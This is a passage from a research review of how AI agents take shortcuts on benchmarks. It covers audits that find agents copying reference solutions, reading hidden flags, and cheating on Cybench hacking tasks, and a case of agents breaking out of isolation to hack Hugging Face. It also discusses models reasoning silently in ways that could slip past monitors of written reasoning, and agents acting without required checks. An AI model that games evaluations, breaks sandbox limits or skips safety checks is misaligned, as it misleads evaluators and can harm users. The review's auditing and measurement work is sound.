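The researchers applied this to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and flagged 431 of them, or 18%. But 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Without Frontier Science, the share falls to about 5%. The researchers also chose the runs from five of the benchmarks because those runs looked suspicious, so even the 5% isn't an estimate for agent benchmarks in general.

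In a comparison with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs, HackDetect caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, for a precision of 94% (29 of 31 flags). Precision would be much lower on a benchmark where copying is rare. If 5% of runs involved copying and the error rates stayed the same, only about a fifth of the flags would be right. The false alarm rate must be lower on at least one other benchmark, where HackDetect flagged none of the 300 runs.

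### How much a shortcut adds

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut with what they call the Mislead gap:

*G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it*

If an agent scores 1.0 on the building-file task when it can access the list of expected changes, and averages 0.6 after the auditor removes the list, the gap is 0.4.

The paper reports gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, but from only five cases. The gap of 1.00 is from the empty submission that got full marks. Two others come from the makers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, and one from a test the researchers built to demonstrate a flaw. These cases show how much a shortcut can raise a score when it works, not how much it inflates a benchmark's average score.

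The smallest gap, 0.447, is from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how long the agent kept trying, so rerunning the first group without access to the papers would give a better estimate of how much the papers helped. When Anthropic reran flagged BrowseComp questions with the leaks blocked, most of the answers were still correct.

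### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from Scale AI, examined 3,810 runs that had received full credit. The runs came from five benchmarks of software and tool use. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

- **Legitimate:** The agent did the intended task.
- **Unearned:** The agent got full credit without doing the intended task, but there isn't enough evidence that it exploited the benchmark on purpose. In one example, an agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file.
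- **Violation:** The pass is unearned, and the record shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grading or was meant to. One agent copied a published version of the file it was supposed to write.

A program first marks suspicious actions, and a language model then reads the run and chooses a label. A second model looks for reasons that label is wrong. If the label was "legitimate", the second model looks for a violation without seeing the first model's decision. If the label was "unearned" or "violation", it sees the first model's reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports it. When the two disagree, another model decides. The second review changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

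To check the models' labels, two of the researchers labeled only 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models matched them on all 31. This comparison leaves out the eight runs that the researchers disagreed about, which were probably the hardest to judge. Even for clear cases, 31 correct labels out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. One researcher was also consistently stricter than the other, so the measured rates depend partly on how strictly runs are judged.

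### Violations on SWE-Bench Pro

About 70% of the violations came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in existing software. The main cause was that agents could find the reference solution in material left in their environment. The table covers tasks that the models passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
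| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 4 (4%) |

The rise in the violation rate from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is probably larger than it looks, because Opus had three attempts at each task and Fable had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt included a violation. For OpenAI's models, the violation rate overstates the change, because GPT-5.1 Codex already had many unearned passes of the other kind. Counting both kinds, its rate of unearned passes was 30%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

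The later falls are harder to interpret because the audit covers only passing runs. If a model stops using a shortcut and fails the task as a result, the task drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the shared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so this selection effect explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall. It matters even less for GPT-6 Astra, which passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

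Selection also makes the ordinary pass rate misleading. In the full sample of 70 tasks, Fable 5.1 had more legitimate passes than the older Fable 5 (32 versus 13), although it had fewer passes overall (36 versus 52). The audit found violations in 4 of Fable 5.1's passes and 39 of Fable 5's. Fable 5 might have solved some of those 39 tasks without the shortcut, so 13 is a minimum estimate of how many it could solve legitimately.

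The newer models may be less inclined to look for reference solutions, or the solutions may have been harder to reach in their runs. Luo and colleagues didn't control for access to the internet or the software's stored history, and they don't attribute the fall to better alignment. Running Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the same environment would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Closing a route and checking that it stays closed

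When Luo and colleagues find a violation, they make the smallest change that blocks it, then replay the agent's recorded actions to confirm that those actions no longer reach the protected material. They also check that the reference solution still passes. Finally, they run new attempts and audit any passes as before.

Three worked examples show why each step matters. In one, a settings field in a SWE-Bench Pro task revealed where to find the reference solution, but the software that ran the task ignored that field. Editing the field would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. The repair that worked removed the solution from the environment the agent used.

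Another task, from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, asks the agent to reconstruct a description of a robot. Three models had found the published description, each from a different source. Blocking one address would not have been enough, so the researchers cut off outside internet access. In three new attempts per model, the only pass was a legitimate one by Fable 5. The task was therefore possible, but much harder than it had seemed from the original scores.

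In the remaining case, the repair blocked the recorded route, and the replay failed as intended. But a copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. The researchers removed the copy and ran another set of attempts, in which one passed legitimately and none accessed the protected material.

A few attempts in which the agent doesn't use a shortcut are weak evidence that the shortcut is no longer available. If an agent finds a leftover copy one time in seven, it has about a 54% chance of missing it in all of four new attempts. An auditor would need about 20 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the agent find it at least once.

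Agents can also fail after a repair for reasons unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues ran every MultiVerse task three times with each combination of model and supporting software. Their published rates imply that about 22% of all passes, and about 8% of GPT-6 Astra's, would become failures on an ordinary rerun. An auditor who closes a route therefore needs control reruns with the route still open, just as the deletion test needs runs with irrelevant text removed. If 30% of passes become failures after the repair and 22% do so without it, the shortcut explains about 8 percentage points of the loss.

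### An audit that found no shortcuts

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AGORA*, a benchmark of 362 questions about large collections of workplace documents. The agent explores a collection by typing commands, often writes code to extract and combine figures, and submits a number. The researchers inspected all 413 correct runs by the two strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found none in which the agent had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning.

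The benchmark's design makes this plausible. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer closed-book and reworded those that revealed where to look. Agents worked in isolated environments without internet access. Correct runs were also fairly long, with a median of 12 tool calls for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini, although a long run can still skip a hop.

Guo and colleagues also argue that a shortcut affecting the whole benchmark would have let models solve more of it, whereas no model solved 56 of the questions. This is good evidence against a shortcut such as a readable answer file, but weak evidence against shortcuts on individual questions, such as a summary document that already contains the combined figure.

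The main weakness is that the people who built the benchmark also inspected the runs and don't report how reliably they could recognize a shortcut. They could test this by mixing in some runs with known shortcuts and having someone else label the runs. Deleting one needed document at a time would also show whether the agents depended on each one, which is hard to judge from reading the runs. The result also applies only to those two models. On SWE-Bench Pro, an audit of GPT-5.1 Codex alone would have found very few violations and given little warning about GPT-5.6 Sol.

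### Clever routes and unearned passes

An agent can skip a planned step and still do the task properly. Suppose the agent finds Orrin Tower's building file by searching for the address, without looking up Calloway's number. The benchmark's makers may not have thought of this method, but it would work just as well for other buildings. Finding the list of expected changes, however, helps only in the test.

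Evaluators can therefore ask whether the same route would work on a new task of the same kind outside the benchmark. A program that fills in blank spreadsheet cells easily passes this test. Copying a reference solution usually fails it, because most people who ask for a repair don't have a solution to copy.

Whether an action counts as a shortcut sometimes depends on what the score is used to measure, as it does with recall. A programmer may be happy for an agent to find a fix that someone has already published, but finding it doesn't show that the agent can write one.

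The agent's intent matters less when an auditor is correcting a score, because the score is too high whether the agent found the answer by accident or went looking for it. The auditor should therefore count all unearned passes, including those with no evidence of deliberate cheating.

Benchmark makers can avoid punishing clever routes by specifying what an agent must establish and leaving the order of its actions open. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this by scoring the answer and the evidence separately. If the question is whether anyone wrote a report after an incident, a correct "no" earns full credit only if the agent searched the places where the report should have been. The same approach would fix the impossible airline tasks, because the agent would have to check the ticket rules before refusing.

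The requirements still need careful review. GroundEval drafts them from a recorded agent run, and a person then corrects the draft. If that agent happened to open the register of architects, the draft might require every agent to open it, and the reviewer would have to notice that using the address also works.

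## What shortcuts do to conclusions about capability

People use multi-hop scores to predict how a model will do on longer tasks and to choose between models. Shortcuts can distort both the predictions and the choices, sometimes badly, although a few uses of a score remain valid despite them.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

Suppose some of the hospital's questions take ten hops to answer, and the only available benchmark has four-hop questions. A simple calculation shows how far the benchmark could mislead the hospital. Assume that a share *s* of the questions has a shortcut that always works. On the rest, the model has to get all *k* hops right, and it gets each one right with probability *p*. Its accuracy is then

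*A = s + (1 − s) × p^k*

With *s* = 0.4, *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the accuracy is about 65%. Someone who doesn't know about the shortcuts would take the fourth root of 65% and conclude that the model gets each hop right about 90% of the time. At that rate, the hospital would expect the model to succeed on about 34% of ten-hop tasks, but the model would actually succeed on about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power).

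The same benchmark score of 65% is compatible with very different abilities, depending on how many questions have a shortcut:

| Questions with a shortcut | Success per hop | Success on ten-hop tasks without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34% |
| 20% | 87% | 24% |
| 40% | 80% | 11% |
| 60% | 59% | 0.6% |

A longer benchmark doesn't solve the problem if it has just as many shortcuts. With *s* = 0.4, the model would score about 46% on ten-hop questions. That is above the forecast of 34%, so an evaluator might decide that the model was even more reliable than they had inferred from the four-hop score.

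The calculation assumes that all hops are equally hard and that getting one right doesn't make the next more likely to be right. But some questions are easier than others at every hop. Suppose the model gets each hop right 95% of the time on half of the questions without shortcuts and 65% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, but the model's success rate on similar ten-hop tasks is about 31%. The forecast from its benchmark score is 41%, which is still too high, but by much less. The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the answer, whereas an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and go back.

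An evaluator who has scores for two question lengths can estimate *p* without running the model again. If the same share of questions has a shortcut at both lengths, *s* cancels out, and the four-hop error rate divided by the two-hop error rate equals 1 + *p*². In the example, the model gets 35.4% of four-hop questions wrong and 21.6% of two-hop ones. The ratio is 1.64, so *p*² is 0.64 and *p* is 80%.

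This estimate is shaky. Even with 500 questions of each length, sampling error could easily put *p* anywhere between 70% and 90%. Real results can also contradict the assumptions. GPT-5 scored 70% on the two-hop chains in AgenticRAGTracer and 39% on the four-hop ones. The ratio of the failure rates is about 2.03, which puts *p* above 100%. The hops in the longer chains were probably harder, or the agent lost track of the steps more often.

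Deletion tests give a more direct estimate. Suppose a model answers 646 of 1,000 four-hop questions correctly, but for 400 of these it still gives the right answer after at least one deletion. Excluding those 400 leaves 600 questions, of which the model answered 246, or 41%, correctly. The fourth root of 41% is 80%, which is the estimated accuracy per hop. This estimate may be too low, because it also excludes questions where the model filled a gap from memory.

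### Choosing between models

If all models use the same shortcuts, their order stays the same but the gaps between them shrink. On four-hop questions without shortcuts, a model with per-hop accuracy *p* = 0.8 scores 41% and one with *p* = 0.9 scores 66%. If both models use shortcuts to answer 40% of the questions correctly, the scores become 65% and 79%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 15. An evaluator would then need more than twice as many questions to be equally sure which model is better.

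A weaker model can rank above a stronger one if it uses shortcuts more often. If each question has four hops, errors on different hops are independent, and shortcuts always give the right answer, a model that gets 85% of hops right and uses a shortcut on 20% of questions scores 62%. A model that gets 80% of hops right but uses a shortcut on 40% of questions scores 65%.

Tao and colleagues tested how a ranking of real models changes when a benchmark requires more of the chain. For REALHOP-LongBench, they wrote 216 new questions with invented entities and competing chains, and spread the evidence through long documents. The prompts ran from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Each question matches one from LongBench v2 only in task style. They tested 16 models on the new questions three times with open-ended answers, then once in the original benchmark's multiple-choice format. The table gives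 accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Original, multiple choice | New, multiple choice | New, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
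| Gap between best and worst of all 16 | 13.9 | 59.2 | 56.5 |

With the multiple-choice format unchanged, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 13.9 points on the original questions to 59.2 on the new ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which led on the original questions, came twelfth in the open-ended ranking. It came fifteenth in the new multiple-choice test, so the change in answer format doesn't explain its drop.

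Gemini 3.5 Flash's original lead over Claude Opus 5 may have been partly luck, since it was only 1.8 points, or four questions, in a single run. If all 16 models had been equally good and answered independently, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 11 points between the best and the worst. The real effect of chance was probably smaller, because some questions are easy or hard for every model. Still, the original scores were too close to support a detailed ranking.

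Most of the change in ranking also comes from two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between the original and open-ended rankings is about 0.58 with those two models and about 0.89 without them. The ranking changes in *LiveBrowseComp* came largely from one model, too.

### Fewer shortcuts or harder questions?

The new questions could separate the models more clearly because they have fewer shortcuts or because they are harder. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the multiple-choice results, since Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the new questions than on the originals. Across all 16 models, the average fell only from about 65% to 58%.

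The two sets may test different skills. LongBench v2 covers many kinds of task, and some of its questions may be hard for reasons unrelated to linking facts. The new questions all require a model to follow a chain of facts and reject alternatives that fit except for one relation, which Claude Opus 5 may be unusually good at.

Tao and colleagues also removed a random fifth of the text from both sets and tested three models. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the original questions, compared with 11.4 to 23.8 points on the new ones. The models depended more on particular passages in the new set. But that doesn't prove they took shortcuts in the original set, because a question about a document's overall argument may be answerable from several places.

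When the researchers deleted the evidence for individual hops in the new set, BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1% for the three models. These figures come from the questions each model had answered correctly, which were only 27% to 41% of the total. A high BNR also doesn't show that a model checked every relation, since a model that guesses among the complete chains can have one too. Accuracy is therefore better evidence of careful reading, and it was low for most of the 16 models.

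In the smaller MuSiQue experiment, replacing the entities and rewriting the evidence more than doubled BNR, but the gap between the best and worst of the three current models hardly changed, from 4.1 to 4.5 points. With both kinds of competing chain, the gap grew to 13.3 points. This suggests that the competing chains caused most of the widening and that stopping models from answering from memory did little to separate them, though 73 questions and three models give only a rough indication.

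Competing chains stop a solver from picking the only museum in the documents, but they also force a solver that was already following the chain to read more carefully. To separate these effects, an auditor could add equally long false chains that end in something other than a museum, which would add reading without giving the solver a second museum to choose. If the gaps between models stayed small, the wide gaps in the full version would more likely come from blocking the shortcut than from the extra reading.

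So the results support using the new ranking to choose a model for documents with many near misses, such as patient files, but they don't show that shortcuts caused Gemini 3.5 Flash's earlier lead.

### When a shortcut hides what a model can do

Shortcuts can also lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. When an agent copies an answer, the evaluator can't tell from that run whether the agent could have worked it out. Counting the run as a failure therefore makes the score a lower bound on the model's capability, as it did for Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

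A shortcut could lower a score even in runs where the agent never uses it. An agent might spend much of its time looking for a published solution, fail to find one, and run out of time on a task it could have solved. Or it might notice an easy way to pass, decide against using it, and put little effort into the real task. Reading the final submission wouldn't reveal either problem.

Running the same tasks with and without the shortcut, and comparing both the legitimate passes and the amount of work the agent did, can show whether the shortcut lowered the agent's performance. If the agent solves more tasks without the shortcut, it did, and the Mislead gap, which Shao and colleagues use to measure inflation, could be negative.

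Such a comparison needs about 170 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55%. With ten runs per condition, a difference of that size could easily be noise. Token counts or the number of tool calls may show a change in effort with fewer runs, but an agent that uses fewer tokens may just have found a better method.

### "Users want answers, not chains"

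If a company's future questions resemble the benchmark's, and the model will have the same documents and tools, the ordinary accuracy score is the right forecast. In the earlier example, the company should expect about 65% of answers to be right, counting those the model reaches through shortcuts.

The forecast fails when the mix of questions changes. If only 10% of the company's own four-hop questions have a shortcut, the same model will get about 47% right. The model can't answer questions about the company's new contracts from memory, and picking the only river in the documents works only if someone has collected documents that mention just one, which benchmark builders do much more often than people who need an answer.

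This defense therefore works for claims about how often a model answers a particular kind of question correctly, but it doesn't support forecasts about longer chains or unfamiliar material.

### "The rankings survive"

Many buyers only want to know which model is best, and shortcuts that help every model equally don't change the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026) provide the best evidence that this can happen in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They used results from 47 public models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. They compared results on each question's original wording with results on a paraphrase, since a model that has memorized the exact question should do worse when the wording changes.

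The rankings based on the original questions and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect memorization. One model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases.

But a paraphrase blocks only one kind of shortcut. A model that associates Orrin Tower with the Tarrow can give the right answer however the question is worded, and the Dunmere article is still the only one that mentions a river. Xiao and Cheng also compared the original ranking with one based on newly written questions and found a correlation of 0.972. They attribute the lower figure to noise from using different questions. That is plausible, but 0.972 is close to 0.97, the point at which they consider reordering to become meaningful.

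The 47 models were also older and ranged from small ones such as Phi-2 to one with 110 billion parameters. Almost any reasonable test would put such different models in roughly the same order. A buyer usually chooses between two or three strong models, and a move of three places in the ranking matters for that choice.

Shortcuts don't always help models equally. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an extreme case. Researchers trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, and it scored 10.8 points higher on average than the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On two of the six benchmarks, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples. That version still scored higher averaged over all six, 61.2% to 53.3%, so using several benchmarks offered some protection against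 ranking the models wrongly.

Agents differ even more because some take the shortcuts they find more often than others. Goodhart Labs is developing a benchmark of tasks that tempt agents to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls very tentative results from this benchmark, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Two tasks accounted for most of Fable 5.2's cheating, so its average depends heavily on which tasks are included. On one of those two tasks, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same models differently because of one sentence in the prompt.

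Cheating also inflated scores unevenly on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that it multiplied some models' pass rates by as much as five, while one of the 22 models didn't cheat.

The defense works best for broad comparisons between models that answer questions without tools. Before trusting a ranking of agents, an evaluator should check that they use shortcuts at similar rates.

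### "Finding a cheap route is a capability"

This is true of an agent that finds the building file by its address. The hard part is deciding which abilities the score is supposed to measure.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, shows how much a test result can depend on the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a prompt saying that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess against the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. When he added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played five runs without the engine and lost all five.

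Five runs are too few to show that the definition always works, since they are compatible with Astra using the engine up to about 45% of the time. But the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. The 19 wins are good evidence that Astra can win at chess with an engine, but almost no evidence of how well it plays without one. Astra never mentioned the engine in its final answers, so someone who read only those answers couldn't have known which ability had produced the wins.

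A shortcut therefore counts in a model's favor if the claim covers it and it will be available when people use the model. An answer key won't be available then. Finding one takes some skill, but a benchmark that leaves keys accessible by accident measures that skill poorly, because the agent's success depends on which files somebody forgot to delete.

### What to report beside accuracy

Xiao and Cheng recommend publishing rankings based on paraphrased questions, with confidence intervals. For multi-hop benchmarks, a reader needs rather more than that:

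- The exact claim that the score is meant to support, and the routes that count as legitimate.
- The same model's closed-book score, averaged over several tries, and its score from single documents where the benchmark supplies them.
- Accuracy for each number of hops, with the number of questions behind each figure.
- BNR, along with the control results, the number of refusals and the share of right answers for which every deletion caused a failure.
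- For agents, the share of passes that were unearned, who or what judged them, and the scores of trivial agents.
- The score after closing any shortcut that agents used, with control reruns. Shao and colleagues note that without such a comparison an auditor can report that a shortcut affected a run but not by how much.
- The number of runs, a confidence interval, the date, the tools, the reasoning setting and the full prompt.

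For the 1,000 four-hop questions in the earlier example, the report could give the model's overall score of 65%, give or take three points, and its score of 41% after the auditor set aside the 400 questions with a possible shortcut. A company with similar questions about public buildings would use the 65%. The hospital should start from the 41% and also test the model on some of its own files, with names removed, because neither score comes from documents like those.

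A team can't get some of these numbers for tasks on the live web, but it can still report the closed-book score and how often the agent named the answer before finding it. If the team can report only one extra figure for a question-answering benchmark, the closed-book score is usually the best choice, because anyone with access to the questions and the model can check it.

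## What shortcuts do to conclusions about safety

Safety evaluators use multi-step tests to judge whether a model could help with an attack, whether its written reasoning would reveal a harmful plan, whether it does the checks a task requires, and whether it will break rules to succeed. Shortcuts can distort all of these judgments, making a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Cheating on hacking tests

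Kouremetis, at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In each task, the agent must exploit a weakness in a program or break a code to obtain a secret string, the flag. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run for signs that the agent had looked up the solution or read the flag from the test's files, and a person settled the disputed cases.

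Cheating was involved in 37.1% of passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only clean passes, those without any sign of cheating. Kouremetis then repeated the tasks with two instructions. The standard one told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe one listed the banned actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The table gives percentages of all attempts.

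| Instruction | Tried to cheat | Passed | Passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 41.5 | 26.1 |
| Standard | 18.6 | 42.2 | 36.0 |
| Severe | 8.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 |

Clean passes rose by eight to ten points, so the agents could evidently have solved some of the tasks they cheated on. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 tasks without an instruction, but only 8 cleanly. With the standard instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. An evaluator who threw out the cheated passes would have concluded that the model could solve about a third of the tasks, when it could solve nearly 90%. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, but the gain of 12 clean passes is larger than the shift of about four tasks that the paper estimates chance alone can cause.

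Counting cheated passes can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and excluding them can make it look less dangerous. A developer that overestimates a model's hacking ability may delay a useful product or deny it to people who defend networks. If the developer underestimates that ability, it may release the model without adequate safeguards, and the people harmed will mostly be outside the company.

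Using the higher score can also hide a danger, even though it seems the safest choice. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 called Cybench "saturated" because of pass rates near 100%, which Anthropic had not audited for cheating. A developer that drops a test for this reason can no longer use it to see whether later models improve. The raw score can also stay flat while honest performance rises, as it did between the first two rows of the table.

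To support a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, an evaluator needs its score with the shortcuts closed and several attempts per task. Agents may put less effort into an honest solution while an easier route is open. Telling them not to cheat takes almost no effort, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the severe instruction. The number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while the number where agents probed the test's own files and settings rose from 15 to 20. Dreadnode's blog post says that the instructions backfired on four models, but the paper attributes the small increases in those models to chance.

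### Shortcuts that also work outside the test

One objection to these figures is that a real attacker can search the web too. Some runs also had no instruction against looking for solutions, so "cheating" is a rather harsh word for what the agents did in those runs.

A shortcut is evidence of danger if it would also work against a real target. A published solution to a Cybench challenge is useless for breaking into a hospital's network, but a published description of a flaw in the hospital's software could be very useful. Kouremetis's study therefore allowed agents to research general attack techniques. Probing the test's own files is harder to judge, because real attackers also search machines for passwords and badly protected settings. An agent that finds the flag this way hasn't solved the puzzle, but it has shown a skill that could do harm elsewhere.

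*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a cybersecurity evaluation. Their score on that evaluation would be weak evidence of how well they could solve its tasks. But the break-in is better evidence of dangerous capability than a legitimate pass would have been, because the target was real.

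An auditor who deletes such runs as unearned passes therefore loses the most important result. For a safety evaluation, it makes more sense to exclude these runs from the score and separately assess what the agent did to get the answer.

### Reasoning that is not written down

One way to catch a harmful plan is to read what a model writes while it reasons. This works better if the model can't link facts without writing out the steps, because a plan with several steps would then have to appear in the text. To test whether a model can do so, researchers ask it two-hop questions and require an immediate answer.

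Shortcuts can make a model look capable of silent reasoning when it isn't. If a model immediately names the Tarrow only because it associates that name with Orrin Tower, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that reading the model's reasoning is of little use.

A model's written reasoning shows no intermediate steps if the model links the facts silently or uses an association. But an association helps only with facts that often appear together in the training data. A plan to attack a particular company depends on facts about that company that probably never appeared together in that data, so the model would have to link them, silently or in writing.

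In the 2024 test that filtered out such associations, the best models rarely linked facts without writing out their reasoning, although the filters left mostly one type of question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) avoided such associations in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. If one document names an invented person's spouse and another gives the spouse's birthplace, no training text directly connects the person to that birthplace.

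Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. The second result is strong evidence of silent reasoning, because a memorized association can't explain it. The failure is harder to interpret, since a model may store a fact from a short round of extra training differently from one that appeared many times in its original training. The models could also combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt, which matters for agents because they usually have documents in their prompts.

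*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested stronger models on unusual combinations of real facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and very few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, immediately gave the right answer to about 60% of the two-hop questions and about a third of the three-hop ones. The much older GPT-4 answered only about 10% of the two-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, all the models did little or no better than chance.

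These results weaken the case for relying on written reasoning. A model that can link three facts without writing out the steps could omit that many steps from its reasoning elsewhere, but a plan with twenty dependent steps would probably still leave traces in the text. Recalling facts about elements is also simpler than planning an attack. Since the ability seems to be growing, evaluators should repeat the test on each new model with fresh combinations of facts.

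### Right outcomes without the checks

Suppose a hospital's assistant has to check for allergies before renewing a prescription. If 5% of the patients in a test are allergic to the drug, an agent that never checks will still do the right thing 95% of the time, so a score based only on outcomes would make it look careful.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent has to find the charge and confirm that it is a duplicate and that the refund conditions apply. A program then checks the log to see whether the agent obtained each fact before issuing the refund. Looking up the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts match.

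The study tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software through which a model uses its tools). When the models only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, they were right in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and harness. When they had to investigate and then take one action themselves, they succeeded in only 31% to 61%. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, scored 97.7% on the first task and 60.3% on the second.

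Skipped checks explain only part of this drop. The two tests used different cases, and an agent that checked everything could still fail the second one by refunding the wrong amount. But Lin and colleagues report that agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the facts. Once the agents had the facts, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

An agent can also look up a record and then ignore it. When the researchers changed the evidence so it no longer supported the action, some agents read the relevant information and took the action anyway. Changing the evidence is much like editing one hop of a question. If an agent refunds a charge whether or not it is a duplicate, the check has no effect on what the agent does.

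An agent can reasonably skip a check to save time if the result could never change the right action. The allergy check does change the right action for 5% of patients, so an agent that skips it puts those patients at risk. A test can expose this shortcut by including many more allergic patients than the hospital normally sees.

### Safety failures in everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of safety failures. It has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or dealing with bills, set in workspaces full of outdated and conflicting files. An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks, which together have 721 requirements, 381 of them about safety. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement for that task.

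The first version of the study, from November 2026, covered 53,100 runs by 12 models. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), 26,151 runs met the correctness requirements, but 2,589 of these (9.9%) failed a safety requirement. ShellBench counts those runs as failures. If it had graded only correctness, the overall pass rate would have been 49% instead of 44%.

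Safety failures occurred in 21% of the runs that also got something else wrong, about twice the rate in the other runs. Correct work is therefore some evidence of safe conduct, but a poor substitute for checking safety directly.

The 9.9% includes more than skipped checks, because ShellBench uses "safety" broadly. On a task about freight invoices, 40% of submissions failed a safety requirement, for example by recommending that the user pay the same invoice twice. Some of these agents may have done a check badly rather than skipped it. In another task, an agent failed on safety because it didn't arrange a child's school pickup.

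The AI judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 89.9% of 278 decisions, and when it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Each task has about four safety requirements, so if the judge wrongly failed 2% of the requirements that an agent had met, it would mark about 8% of safe runs as unsafe. The true rate could therefore be well below 9.9%, or above it if the judge more often missed real failures.

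Asking the agent to name its sources doesn't show whether it made the checks either. In the December version of the study, 828 of 846 attempts at the restaurant task chose the right place, but 518 failed only because the answer didn't name all the required files. Koc and colleagues point out that these counts can't show which records an agent read. An agent may check the budget without mentioning the file, or name a file it never opened.

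The study also shows why one good run is weak evidence of reliable conduct. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% in all three. A hospital would care much more about the second figure.

### Claiming to have read the files

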